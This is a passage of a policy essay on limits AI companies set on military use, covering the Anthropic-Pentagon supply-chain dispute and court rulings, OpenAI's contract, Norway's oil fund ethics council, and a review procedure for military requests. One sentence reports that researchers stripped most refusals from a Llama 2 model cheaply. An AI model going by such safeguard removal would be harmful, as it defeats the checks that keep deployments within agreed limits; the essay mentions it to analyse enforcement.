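On 26 February, Amodei (2026) gave a different justification for each limit in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He argued that surveillance law has not caught up with AI. The government may buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a capable model can combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical for defence, but said that today's models are not reliable enough to run them safely.

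The Mestad committee objected to machines making the decision to kill, no matter how accurate they became. Anthropic's stated argument about weapons is easier to accept, but it would mostly no longer apply if tests showed that a model distinguished soldiers from civilians better than a trained crew does.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. Or the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to serve national defence. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradict each other, since one implies that Claude is a danger and the other that it is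 indispensable.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

The government's main complaint was that Anthropic wanted a veto over operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, cited a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which Anthropic's leaders reportedly said the department would have to call for approval whenever it wanted an exception to a red line. He also cited an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. Anthropic later said its exceptions limited "high-level usage areas" and left operational decisions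 to the military.

Anthropic probably weakened its case by offering exceptions by telephone. A supplier that can lift a ban on request has a say in individual battles, which it would not have if the ban on that type of use were fixed.

### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. The first law, section 3252 of the military code, lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of national security systems when an "adversary" may sabotage them or "maliciously introduce unwanted function". The second, section 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review a designation under it.

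Judge Rita Lin in California ruled the first designation unlawful on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, and that Hegseth had no authority to order every defence contractor to boycott the company.

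Lin relied heavily on the government's conduct. Michael had justified the designation by warning of hidden "backdoors", but Anthropic showed that it cannot alter or shut down a model after delivery. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had e-mailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here." Under the ruling, the Pentagon can still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

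The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the second designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

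Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held that a risk exists under the 2018 law if any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Good intentions are no defence, because the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had no remote switch, but it shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions for ever. The majority also rejected the free-speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

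Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so Henderson read that word as covering only deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of limits the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings are compatible on the meaning of "supply-chain risk", because the laws define it differently, and the D.C. judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. They are much harder to reconcile on speech, because Lin inferred retaliation from the insults in Hegseth's and Trump's posts, while the appeals court treated the refusal of the clause as a failed negotiation.

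Both seem to have happened. A failed negotiation explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not a ban on unrelated business between Anthropic and every military contractor.

As of early December 2026, the second designation remains in force. It keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the appeals ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

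### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It announced three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The contract permits "all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had refused.

OpenAI argues that its deal protects the red lines better than Anthropic's did because it doesn't depend on contract wording alone. The model runs only on cloud servers, with safety software that OpenAI controls and can update. OpenAI won't supply a version without its usual safety training or install a model on devices in the field. Engineers with security clearances work alongside the customer. Anthropic's limit was purely contractual. The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude or read the risk scores produced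 by the monitoring built into the government version.

Anthropic had the firmer promise, but OpenAI is better able to notice a breach. That ability matters only if the contract forbids something, and OpenAI's contract forbids little about autonomous weapons. It says the model may not "independently direct" such weapons in cases "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Pentagon policy allows autonomous weapons with senior approval, so officials could approve one and stay within the clause. OpenAI responds that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on board, which the contract's cloud-only terms rule out. A drone that must work while an enemy jams its radio link does need one, but a weapon with a working link could take its instructions from a server.

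OpenAI also says that later changes to the law cannot loosen its limits, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) addresses this question. The contract's published text only partly supports OpenAI's claim. It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, but only in the sentence that requires testing. The sentence about human control mentions "Department policy" without a date, which a Pentagon lawyer could read as whatever policy is in force when the weapon is used.

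OpenAI got much more on surveillance. After a public backlash, it added wording on 2 March that forbids deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. Amodei had used such purchases to show why "lawful" was too weak a limit. The new text also covers the tracking of one person, whereas Anthropic's covered only mass surveillance. However, the word "intentionally" weakens OpenAI's text because it exempts data on Americans that an analyst collects while looking for something else.

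The Pentagon let OpenAI keep the kind of control that it treated as a danger when Anthropic had it. Michael's case against Anthropic included its ability to alter Claude's safeguards. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety software and can change it at any time. It has also told the government that it opposes the designation of Anthropic. Under the appeals court's reading, which makes motive irrelevant, the Pentagon could probably designate OpenAI as well.

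### How four phrases decide cases

A contract that allows "all lawful uses" permits the request to rank several thousand sites, since no law forbids decision support. An indiscriminate attack would breach the contract, because the law of armed conflict prohibits it. But the customer decides what is lawful, usually in secret, so the phrase adds almost nothing to the duties an army already has. It also gives the supplier no grounds to refuse uses that the law has not yet addressed. The Decoder made the same criticism of OpenAI's contract when it appeared.

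**"Autonomous weapons".** Suppose a drone chooses and attacks soldiers by itself while an operator watches and can call off the strike. The Pentagon classes this as an autonomous weapon. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely", so the operator's presence might take the drone outside Anthropic's limit. Google's agreement reportedly opposes autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision, which the operator arguably provides. OpenAI's clause applies only if some rule requires human control, though its ban on installing models in the field would probably stop the project. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that attack people, which would cover this drone regardless of the operator. If there were a swarm of 50 drones, the operator could hardly review each strike, yet the Pentagon, Anthropic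 and Google definitions would still give much the same answers.

Limits on "domestic mass surveillance" protect a supplier's fellow citizens. Amodei's statement supports lawful foreign intelligence work, and OpenAI's text covers "U.S. persons and nationals". An American agency that recorded every phone call in a foreign city, as Israel's Unit 8200 reportedly did with Palestinians' calls, would not break either limit. However, OpenAI separately requires a new agreement before it serves the intelligence agencies. Microsoft's rule against mass surveillance of "civilians" would cover people in the foreign city.

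**"Human responsibility for the use of force".** OpenAI used this phrase for one of its safety principles when it announced the deal. *Perfectly Transparent*, a blog post by drew337494, argues that the contract doesn't quite prohibit the uses that the announcement appears to exclude. Responsibility is a weaker requirement than control. A general who launches weapons that pick their own targets can accept responsibility for whatever they hit without knowing what that will be. A clause that required a person to choose or confirm each target would settle the case of the 50 drones.

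### Whether companies should limit their own governments

Among the insults in his post attacking Anthropic, Hegseth made a serious argument that voters and their commander-in-chief, not "unelected tech executives," should decide how the armed forces fight. Voters can remove a president, Congress can withhold money, and courts can hear complaints, but the public has no way to dismiss a company's chief executive. Executives also don't read the intelligence behind an operation and may judge it from news reports. An army cannot safely base its plans on a tool whose maker may object in the middle of a battle.

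The argument applies even if Anthropic's limits were good. If one company may refuse to help with surveillance, the owner of another may refuse to help defend an ally whose government he dislikes, or serve one party's administration more willingly than another's. In a country with only a few leading AI developers, such choices would amount to a private defence policy. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

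Defenders of company limits reply that a seller who declines a contract isn't governing anyone. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could choose not to buy Claude if the model didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). They also argue that engineers routinely state what a product cannot safely do, and that a crane maker who refuses to certify a crane for 50 tonnes doesn't thereby control the building site. In their view, the developer knows better than the customer how its model fails.

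The government also partly decides for itself what counts as "lawful." The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are a department directive, which it can revise without a vote in Congress. Congress has not yet passed the limits on buying personal data that Amodei wants.

Another reason for suppliers to set limits is stronger for AI than for other military goods. Watching a whole population, or fighting a war against it, used to require thousands of analysts and soldiers, some of whom would refuse orders they found shameful. Software that does their work removes that check, and a supplier's limits restore a small part of it.

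Both arguments are strong, and which one applies depends largely on the terms of the refusal. While Claude was the only model on the Pentagon's classified networks, Anthropic's refusal came close to a veto, because the army could not quickly replace Claude. With eight suppliers, the army loses only one product if one of them refuses. Commanders can plan around a limit on a type of use if it is fixed before delivery, but not around a supplier's right to approve each operation.

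The democratic argument is therefore convincing against suppliers who want a say in operations, but much weaker against those who publish a few fixed limits and leave the government free to buy elsewhere. It would become stronger again if all eight suppliers adopted the same limit. Congress could then decide by law whether the army should be allowed to use AI in that way, which would be more democratic than a company's policy or a Secretary's deadline.

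Even a strong version of the government's case supports only choosing another supplier, and Lin noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to do that. It does not support punishing a company for its terms, because punishment also discourages the other seven companies from proposing terms.

### What exclusion lists have that these texts lack

Norway's Council on Ethics published its reasons, so outsiders could compare the Boeing and Thales cases and argue about the difference. Anthropic and OpenAI have explained their limits unusually fully, but only because their dispute became public. None of the companies in the table regularly publishes which military requests it has accepted or refused, and why. A general with a borderline request therefore has no published decisions to consult, and neither does a critic who suspects that one army gets easier terms than another.

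The military terms contain almost no rules on weapon components. Anthropic's public policy comes closest, covering software components for weapons and the fitting of weapons to drones, but the Pentagon signed different terms. OpenAI's contract forbids its model to "direct" certain weapons. A model would not be directing a drone that hunts people if it only wrote and tested the drone's control software. Under the Council's BAE Systems precedent, though, that work could well count as a key component.

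Most of the customer clauses depend on the buyer's country or on whether the company trusts the buyer. Meta exempts allies, and Anthropic deals with "carefully selected" government entities without publishing how it selects them. Unlike Norway's arms-sales criterion, no published clause in the table makes supply depend on how an army has fought. An allied army with a long record of bombing hospitals could therefore qualify for a waiver that a careful army outside the alliance would not get.

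More surprisingly, neither Anthropic's two exceptions nor OpenAI's three red lines mention nuclear launch. OpenAI's contract covers it indirectly by banning models from taking over decisions that the rules reserve for a person. An explicit clause would require nothing beyond what the United States has already promised.

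## Who should decide, and how decisions are checked, revised or overruled

A rule on military use has little effect until someone applies it to a request. When an army asks for a model to rank several thousand sites, a sales director and an export official may read the same rule differently, partly because they answer to different people. Norwegian politicians have moved the power to decide more than once since 2004 and are now arguing about it again.

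### Four possible deciders

The simplest arrangement leaves the decision to the customer's own lawyers, as a contract for "all lawful uses" does. Military lawyers can read the secret intelligence behind an operation and advise a commander against a particular strike. States that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also check whether each new weapon would be lawful. But these lawyers work for the force they advise. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the US Army and Air Force, saying he did not want "roadblocks". Military lawyers also rule only on legality, so they have no reason to stop a lawful use that a supplier rejects on moral grounds.

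A government licensing office is further from the fighting, and courts can review its decisions. In June 2019 the Court of Appeal in London found that British ministers had acted unlawfully when they licensed arms sales to Saudi Arabia, because they had not assessed whether the Saudi-led coalition had broken humanitarian law in earlier air strikes on Yemen. The court left that assessment to the ministers, whose government wanted the sales. They concluded that any violations were isolated incidents and resumed licensing in July 2020.

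A company can also review its own contracts, since its staff know the product best and can refuse a deal before it is signed. Microsoft has long had an internal committee on AI ethics. Eric Horvitz, one of the committee's leaders, said in 2018 that its advice had cut off significant sales and added limits on use to other contracts. He named no customers, so outsiders can't tell how strict the committee was. A few years later, Microsoft went ahead with a storage arrangement with Israel's Unit 8200, which the committee may or may not have reviewed.

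The American company Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, set up an ethics board of outsiders in 2018. The board advised against putting face recognition on police body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced a plan to put such drones in schools. Nine board members resigned. The board's vote had not stopped the plan, but publicity about the resignations led Axon to pause it. Members who have resigned cannot use that method again.

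Google's outside advisory council on AI lasted little more than a week in 2019. Employees objected to the political views of one member, and Google dissolved the council before it had reviewed anything.

Norway separates the two jobs, so that an independent council assesses each company and another body decides what to do about it.

### How Norway separated advice from decision

Until 2015 Norway's Ministry of Finance decided which companies to exclude from the oil fund, on the advice of the Council on Ethics. In 2013 experts led by Elroy Dimson of London Business School recommended merging the Council into Norges Bank Investment Management, the part of the central bank that runs the fund, according to IPE, a magazine for pension investors. They also wanted the manager to set out in detail the steps it would take before excluding a company.

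The next finance minister, Siv Jensen, planned to disband the Council. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway's Pension Fund Global to shift exclusion powers to Norges Bank* explains that the government partly wanted to stop people abroad from seeing exclusions as politically motivated. The Council survived, but exclusion decisions passed from the ministry to Norges Bank. Members of parliament still give the same reason for the arrangement, which *Innst. 418 S*, a 2026 text from the Norwegian parliament (Stortinget), describes as keeping politicians at arm's length from decisions on individual companies.

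The Council makes its own judgments, but the ministry appoints its members for four-year terms from the Bank's nominations and sets their pay and the Council's budget. One current member, Egil Matsen, used to be the deputy governor of the Bank with particular responsibility for the fund, according to the Norwegian government. His experience is useful, but he once ran part of the institution the Council advises.

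Until November 2025, the Council chose its own cases, and the public could read its recommendation beside the Bank's decision. I think publishing both made the Council a real check, because anyone could see that the Bank had kept KDDI under observation when the Council wanted it excluded. Norges Bank's Supervisory Council also has a duty to supervise the Bank's operations and report to parliament (*Report for 2025*). Menon (2024), an outside review, concluded that the fund's exclusions and observations followed the guidelines.

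### Why parliament suspended the recommendations

The fund drew heavy criticism in the summer of 2025 for its Israeli shareholdings. *Er Oljefondet et politisk verktøy* (2025), from the Norwegian think tank Civita, follows the events of that August. On 11 August the fund's managers announced that they had sold all their shares in about ten more Israeli companies and were ending their contracts with Israeli fund managers. Chief executive Nicolai Tangen said they were acting in a very special conflict situation. Later that month the Bank announced that it was excluding Caterpillar and five Israeli banks, this time on the Council's advice. The State Department publicly disapproved of the Caterpillar decision.

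On 23 October Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg argued in a speech that the system needed a review. According to IPE, he said that AI, space technology and data analysis had become central to both war and ordinary life, blurring the line between military and civilian technology. He also said that a United Nations special rapporteur had linked Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon to Israel's occupation and the war in Gaza, and that the Council had written earlier in the year that it was investigating several technology companies. Technology companies were the fund's six largest shareholdings and made up about 10% of its value. Without the world's largest companies, Stoltenberg said, the fund "can hardly remain a global index fund".

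Norges Bank manages Norway's fund, and people judge the Bank by comparing the fund's returns with a benchmark index, a list of shares weighted by size. If Microsoft leaves the fund but stays in the index, the Bank falls behind whenever Microsoft does well, for a reason unrelated to its skill. In an August 2025 letter, Norges Bank (2025) repeated its earlier advice that any ethical, political or security limits on the fund should also apply to the index. That would make the comparison fair, though Norwegians would still miss out on Microsoft's gains.

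On 4 November parliament told the government to review the framework, and voted to stop the Council from recommending exclusions and the Bank from making them during the review. The Conservatives, the Progress Party, the Christian Democrats and the Centre Party backed the Labour government's proposal, according to FriFagbevegelse's *Ny rapport om Oljefondet* (2026). Kirsti Bergstø, leader of the Socialist Left, which usually cooperates with the government, called Labour's approach a betrayal. ICAN Norge's *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?* objects that parliament skipped the usual committee stage, but IPE reported that leading Norwegian academics praised Stoltenberg's decisiveness.

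IPE thought Stoltenberg was mainly trying to avoid forced sales of technology shares. It is harder to tell how much American anger mattered. The Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision* (2025) gives the reasons as the worst security situation since the Second World War, complicated supply chains and the blurred line between military and civilian technology. It does not mention Washington.

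The fear of forced sales was overstated in one respect, because the case against Microsoft or Amazon would have concerned conduct, for which exclusion was optional. The Bank could have responded to a recommendation to exclude Microsoft by talking to the company instead, as it had with ten other companies. But it could not have refused quietly, because the Council would have published its reasons. The suspension spared the Bank and the government an awkward public disagreement.

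Stoltenberg still had a serious point, because a system built for small holdings in many companies may not suit a market in which a few companies are this large. But a holding's size can also be a reason against it. In May 2026 the Bank's governor told parliament that a few technology companies now made up a large share of the portfolio, and that the ministry was examining this concentration as a risk. Bache (2026), in *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, also said the Bank took seriously the criticism of how it had handled Gaza.

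### What the interim guidelines changed

The Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) kept almost the same criteria but changed what happens when a company breaches them. The Council tells the Bank which companies it has identified, and the Bank takes this into account when it talks to companies and votes at their meetings. The Bank may still sell shares within its ordinary investment mandate. Companies can leave the exclusion list if the Council recommends it and the Bank agrees, but no company can be added.

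The Council on Ethics says it will apply the same threshold to its new risk assessments as it did to its old recommendations, but the public will not see the assessments. A case that would have put a company on the exclusion list in October 2025, with 20 pages of reasons, might now lead to a confidential letter and a meeting.

The Bank can still sell holdings, so critics have sometimes overstated their case. In May 2026, Bache listed risk-based sales among its tools. But those sales require no ethical finding or published reasons, so other investors, who used to read the Council's work, learn nothing from them. Cecilie Hellestveit, a former Council member, told the newspaper Klassekampen that Norway had lost power as a driver of ethical investment (Gjerde and Andreassen, 2026, *Mener Etikkrådet har blitt tannløst*).

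### The committee's division of roles

The Gjedrem committee would restore exclusions but divide the work differently.

| | Until November 2025 | Interim guidelines | Committee's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Council gives the Bank | A recommendation to exclude or observe | A risk assessment | A risk assessment, without proposing a response |
| What the Bank can do | Exclude, observe or engage | Engage, vote, or sell within its mandate | Normally engage first, and exclude if that fails |
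| What the public sees | The recommendation and the decision | Readmissions and the existing list | Exclusions and the reasons for them |

Engagement means using a shareholder's rights, such as meetings with management and votes, to change what a company does. The Bank already had to consider engagement before excluding a company, and the proposal makes it the normal first step. Letting the Bank choose makes some sense, because it knows whether it has any influence over a company, and the old rules did not allow the Council to recommend engagement.

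NHH reports that the committee also wants the Bank to rehearse what it will do if a conflict turns into a war. An AI company has at least as much reason to rehearse. If it doesn't consider suspending an army's access until the middle of an offensive, it will decide in a hurry, and soldiers may lose a tool they were relying on.

Under the most contested change, Tveitdal reports that financial concerns could in some cases outweigh ethical ones, because extensive exclusions might limit the fund's choices and weaken its long-term return. This would depart from the position of a unanimous parliament in 2021, which treated earning a return and avoiding serious wrongs as equally important.

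### Engagement against refusal

The unions' case against the new approach comes mainly from Grova, who accepts that investors should normally try engagement first but argues that engagement loses its force when a company knows the investor cannot divest. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights took the same view in March 2026, finding that removing the option to divest conflicts with the UN's Guiding Principles. Grova also rejects any exemption for companies too large for an index fund to sell, and points out that the fund excluded Walmart in 2006.

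Politicians on the left reacted more sharply to the committee's whole package, including the exemption for allied nuclear weapons. Oda Indgaard of the Greens told the news agency NTB that adopting the package would mean "full ethical collapse" for parliament. The Nordic Center for Sustainable Finance told Tveitdal that the financial exception would weaken the fund's climate requirements in practice.

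The committee answers that exclusion would remain available, that a professionally independent Council would keep investigating, and that future generations have a claim on the fund's returns. Gjedrem said that the fund is not and should not be an "influence fund", meaning one that uses its money to change the world. That seems slightly at odds with a plan to influence companies before selling their shares, but the two are consistent if engagement serves only to bring a company back within the rules.

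This reply answers the UN group's objection, since the Bank could sell again for ethical reasons, but it does not fully answer the worry about who chooses. People judge the Bank on returns, and excluding a company costs more when the holding is larger, so the Bank will be most tempted to keep talking to the companies that matter most. Menon had already examined in 2024 whether the Bank chose engagement for larger companies.

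Experience with observation gives engagement some support. Between 2015 and 2025 the Bank ended its observation of 12 companies. It excluded two and stopped observing the other ten because the Council no longer considered the risk unacceptable. But the Council probably recommended observation mostly for companies that already showed signs of improving. The fund also usually owns only one or two percent of a company, so its opinion is one among many. Under observation, KDDI has tightened its checks in Myanmar but kept its partner.

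Two additions would make the committee's model much easier to trust. The first is to publish the Council's finding whenever it calls a risk unacceptable, even if the Bank keeps the shares. The committee wants the reasons for exclusions to be public, but publishing only those would hide the cases where financial concerns outweighed ethical ones. The second is a deadline for engagement, which can continue as long as a company keeps responding, whereas observation normally lasts four years. The written steps before exclusion that the Dimson group requested would also help here.

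None of this is law yet, and the interim guidelines apply at least until parliament considers the white paper due in spring 2027. Stoltenberg has assured LO that the new framework will be based on the UN principles and the corresponding OECD guidelines. The Greens and the Socialist Left oppose the proposals, but Labour could pass them with the four parties that voted for the suspension.

### What an AI supplier can see and stop

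An AI company that supplies an army often assesses the customer, makes the decision, and earns the revenue itself. Unlike a shareholder, it can monitor how the customer uses a model, make the model refuse certain requests, suspend access, and send engineers to work beside the customer. How well these measures work depends on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | Can the supplier see the use? | Can it block a request? | Can it cut off access? |
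|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's commercial cloud | Yes, unless it has promised not to read content | Yes | Yes, unless the contract forbids it |
| A classified cloud where the supplier runs the safety software | Only through staff with clearance | Yes, within the contract | Depends on the contract |
| The army's own classified network, after delivery | No | Only through refusals trained into the model | No, but it can withhold the next version |
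| Anywhere, from downloaded weights | No | Only through trained refusals, which users can remove | No |

Microsoft's ordinary cloud business belongs in the top row and OpenAI's Pentagon agreement in the second. Anthropic's government version of Claude was closer to the third, and Meta's Llama models are in the last. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues removed most of the refusals from the largest Llama 2 model for less than $200, so a licence that bans military use relies almost entirely on the user's honesty.

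The delivery method is therefore part of the decision to approve a request. A company that wants to rely on monitoring has to choose the method before signing, because it cannot add monitoring to weights it has already handed over.

### How well suppliers enforce their rules

Suppliers have acted quickly against hostile governments. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts linked to five hacking groups working for China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. One group, which Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, belongs to Russian military intelligence and had used the models to research satellite communications and radar. The groups had ordinary accounts on the suppliers' own servers, where misuse is easiest to catch, and closing those accounts did not mean offending an important customer.

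There are far fewer public cases of companies enforcing their terms against friendly armies. The clearest case of a large technology company withdrawing services from a military customer for breaking its terms is Microsoft's cut-off of Unit 8200, which came only after a newspaper investigation. No comparable case involving the American armed forces seems to have become public. They may be following the rules, or outsiders may be unable to detect breaches. Even Amodei did not know what part Claude had played in the Minab strike.

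A contract can also remove a company's power to suspend service. In October 2025 the Guardian reported, citing Israeli finance ministry documents, that Google and Amazon's cloud contract with the Israeli government forbids them to cut off its access even if it breaks their terms of service. If that is right, their usage policies still restrict what Israeli units may do, but the companies have given up the main way of enforcing them. Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move its recordings to Amazon.

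Engineers who work beside the customer probably see the most of how the AI is used. But their clearances may forbid them to tell their employer what they learn, and after a year in the same office they may share the customer's view of the work. A company can reduce the problem by making sure that at least one person who can refuse a use, and who doesn't report to the sales department, has a clearance and can hear the engineers' concerns.

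The Norwegian Council learned from roughly 125 meetings with companies that firms often had good policies against abuse but their staff did not follow them. It therefore started asking for concrete evidence, such as risk assessments, whistleblowing reports and action plans. An AI company could likewise ask an army for the results of its tests on officers who review targets, and withhold the next model version until it receives them. Once a model has been delivered to a classified network, withholding updates is about the only leverage the company has left, and it works slowly enough that an army can plan around it.

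Customers need protection from bad decisions as well. Companies could correct mistakes in the Council's drafts in conduct cases, and the Council reviewed every exclusion each year. An army that is refused should be able to see the reasons, respond to them, and ask again when the facts change. This would be a small burden on a supplier, and it might have prevented some of the arguments between Anthropic and the Pentagon over telephone calls about exceptions.

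### Signs that a process is failing

| Failure | Sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secret reasons | Outsiders can't explain why two similar requests got different answers | Norway's unpublished risk assessments since November 2025 |
| Exceptions by customer | The ban stays in the text while the list of exempt buyers grows | Meta's waivers for Llama |
| No review date | The stated reason concerns work that has ended, or a model nobody uses any more | Honeywell's exclusion over tritium |
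| Drift from use to use | Staff compare a new request with the last approval, not with the original rule | Claude's path from intelligence analysis to Maven |
| Suspending the adviser | Those in charge stop the advice instead of answering it | The Norwegian vote of November 2025 |

Secrecy is hard to judge because some of it is legitimate. Neither an army nor its supplier can publish the army's targets. But the supplier can publish the type of use, the test it applied and the decision it reached, as a court can publish a ruling with the names removed. If a company publishes nothing about its military decisions, not even its refusals, military secrecy is probably not the whole reason.

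Gradual expansion of a model's military use is harder to notice from inside, because each step looks small. Claude went from analysing foreign intelligence in 2024 to being used in Maven by early 2026. Summarising reports about a building is close to listing it as a possible target, and listing it is close to ranking it. These steps take the model from describing the world to influencing who is killed, and the change may go unnoticed if nobody has to sign off on it. A company can guard against this by tying each approval to a stage of an attack, so that staff need a new decision before they use a model approved for finding possible targets to rank them.

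A company may loosen a rule without drifting if it has learned that its safeguards work or that a ban stopped harmless uses. It should be able to say what it learned and when. If its only explanation is that the new request is similar to the last one, the reviewers should go back to the original rule and decide the request as if it were the first.

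## Eight military uses classified step by step

The tests depend on each other, so a reviewer needs to apply them in a fixed order. For example, the reviewer needs to know whether a weapon is forbidden before asking whether a model is a key component of it. The procedure below puts the precedents in one such order. No company, investor or regulator uses it in this form, and because some precedents conflict, the same cases could support a different procedure.

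### One procedure from the separate tests

1. Facts. The reviewer gets answers to the eight questions for a supplier, such as which layer the company provides and where the output enters an attack. If a missing answer could change the outcome, the request goes to review.
2. Forbidden list. If the model itself would carry out a use that the company forbids to every customer, the company refuses.
3. Component. If the model would become part of a forbidden weapon, the reviewer asks whether it is both essential and tailor-made, and the company refuses if it is. For lawful weapons and uses, the same answers count only at step 6.
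4. Dual use. A version that civilians can also buy escapes step 3, unless tests show that it makes a forbidden weapon work without any changes.
5. Customer. The reviewer looks for findings that the armed force seriously and systematically violates the law of war or people's rights, in a way this use would serve.
6. Closeness. The reviewer judges how much such a violation would depend on the company, whether the company adapted its product, and what it has done to prevent harm. A close contribution to a violation found at step 5 leads to refusal, but a distant one usually does not.
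7. Enforceability. For each condition the company wants to set, the reviewer asks who would notice a breach and what the company could then do. A condition that nobody can check doesn't count.
8. Decision. The company permits the use, permits it with conditions, refers it to review or refuses it.

Review means that cleared staff outside the sales department find the missing fact or settle a conflict between precedents. The review needs a deadline, because otherwise it becomes a refusal without reasons.

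Where the precedents conflict, the steps omit the word "solely" from the definition of a key component, as the pension company KLP did. The classification does not depend on whether a competitor would take the work, the same approach Norway's Council on Ethics took to the Minuteman contracts. The steps also use the Norwegian standard of "unacceptable risk" instead of certain knowledge, because a supplier to a secretive customer will seldom have such knowledge.

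The steps still require a lot of judgment. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record a warning that teams cannot reduce ethical assessment to a checklist, since they have to find acceptable trade-offs in each case.

### Four requests that a company can mostly accept

All eight requests come from the same imaginary customer, the armed forces of the company's own country, which are at war with a neighbour. No court or United Nations body has found that these forces systematically break the law of war. Except where noted in the table, the model runs on a classified cloud where the company controls the safety software.

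| Step | Translating repair manuals | Planning fuel supply | Summarising intercepted messages | Ranking targets for an officer's approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Ordinary model; mechanics keep the originals | Ordinary model; planners check its plans | Ordinary model; enemy military radio | Version trained to recognise launchers; officers approve each strike |
| Forbidden list | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
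| Component | Neither essential nor tailor-made | Useful, not tailor-made | Essential at high volume, not tailor-made | Essential at this pace and tailor-made, but for a lawful use |
| Dual use | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt |
| Customer | No finding | No finding | No finding | No finding |
| Closeness | Distant | Distant | Close | Very close |
| Enforceability | No conditions needed | No conditions needed | Company can check volume | Army can share test results |
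| Decision | Permit | Permit | Permit with conditions | Permit with conditions |
| Main precedent | Upkeep of buildings at a warhead plant | Transport aircraft, a low priority under Norway's arms-sales criterion | Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Tritium, for tailoring; the Council's standard for states |
| Fact that would change it | The manuals belong to a forbidden weapon | The fuel serves a campaign of unlawful strikes | The messages come from a whole population | Officers miss most planted errors |

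Translating equipment manuals is hard to classify only when the equipment is forbidden, such as a drone that hunts people. A lenient reader would permit it, because the drone flies without the translation and the army could hire translators. A strict reader would refuse, following KLP, which counts repair as support for a banned weapon.

For lawful equipment, the main worry is accuracy, since a mistranslated torque setting can cause a helicopter to crash. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), excludes common office tools only where the risk from what they produce is low. The directive could therefore cover a translation tool used on a maintenance manual but not the same tool used on a canteen menu.

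For fuel planning, a lenient reader would compare the supplier to the food companies that the Norwegian fund kept despite their sales to West Bank settlements. A strict reader would point out that aircraft cannot bomb without fuel. Governments have sometimes acted on the strict view, as when the United States stopped refuelling the Saudi-led coalition's aircraft in flight in November 2018, after long criticism of the coalition's strikes on civilians in Yemen.

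The most important factor is probably how specific the plan is. A model that works out an army's fuel needs for the year is far from any particular strike. One that schedules tankers for a squadron is much closer, and if a court had found that the squadron repeatedly hit civilians, the company should refuse that use.

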